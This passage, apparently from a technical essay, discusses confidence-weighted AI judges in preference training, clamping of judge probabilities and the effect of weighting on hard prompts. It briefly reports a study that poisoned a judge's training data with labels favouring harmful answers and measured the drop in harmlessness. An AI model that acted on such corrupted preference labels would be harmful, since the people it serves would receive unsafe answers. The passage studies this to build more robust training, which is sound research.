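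A similar problem appeared when Afzali and colleagues used a small Qwen model to judge new responses during training. The judge had learned from a fixed set of older responses, which differed from the new ones. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on the judge's weighted verdicts scored 55.1% on dialogue and 46.2% on summaries, compared with 85.3% and 66.9% for a model trained with a dedicated reward model. Leaving out the weights made little difference (56.3% and 44.1%), so the judge's confidence was not a useful sign that its verdicts had become unreliable.

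One result from the same team goes against the objection. They added labels to the small model's training data that rated harmful answers as better, which should have made the model confidently wrong. As the share of such labels rose from 5% to 20%, the score on harmlessness prompts fell by 4.2 points for the weighted method and 7.9 for the unweighted one. Confidence weights did not make the damage worse, although the two methods probably also differ in how well the small model learns.

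Limiting the judge's confidence is a simple protection against overconfidence. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used a language model's probabilities as soft labels to train a preference model for reinforcement learning. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, it became nearly certain of most verdicts. Constitutional AI therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, and found that this worked better. For a verdict with 99% confidence, clamping at 60% lowers the target lead from 4.6 to 0.41. Clamping also gives verdicts with 65% and 99% confidence the same target, so it makes sense only if the judge's high figures carry little information.

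### Whether hard prompts lose influence

Low confidence is common on difficult prompts, so weighting by confidence moves training towards easy ones. Suppose a calibrated judge is 95% confident on the easy half of the prompts and 60% confident on the hard half. Wrong verdicts partly cancel correct ones, so without weights the average initial push towards the better response is 0.45 on the easy prompts and 0.10 on the hard ones. Weights of $2p-1$, where $p$ is the judge's confidence, reduce these to 0.405 and 0.02. This raises the influence of the easy prompts from 4.5 times that of the hard ones to about 20 times.

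This is sensible if the model learns the same thing from easy and hard prompts, because the easy ones give a less noisy signal. The drawback is that the model learns less about anything only the hard prompts require, such as checking a long proof. DPO's gradient factor offsets some of the imbalance later in training, once the model orders the easy pairs correctly by a wide margin.

There is little direct evidence on how much this matters. Houliston and colleagues report that their penalties also improved answers to prompts whose training responses had high uncertainty, which suggests that careful use of uncertainty need not harm performance on these prompts. But their preferred penalty starts by strengthening the training signal from uncertain pairs, so the result may not apply to weights that weaken it from the start. Afzali and colleagues tested favouring the most confident 30% of pairs,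 but they measured average performance, which could rise even if the model got worse on hard prompts.

A judge's low confidence doesn't always mean that a prompt is hard. One of the low-confidence pairs that Afzali and colleagues print consists of two identical replies, "You're welcome." Ignoring that pair does no harm, but ignoring two long proofs that the judge can't tell apart could discard a useful comparison, because one may be right and the other wrong.

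For pairs like the proofs, getting a better judgment is more useful than lowering the weight, but repeating the same judgment is an inefficient way to get one. If each verdict is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote needs about 17 verdicts to be right 80% of the time. The real number would be higher because one model repeats many of its errors. An automatic checker, a stronger judge or a person is usually a better use of the same budget, and the confidence figures can help decide which pairs to send to them.
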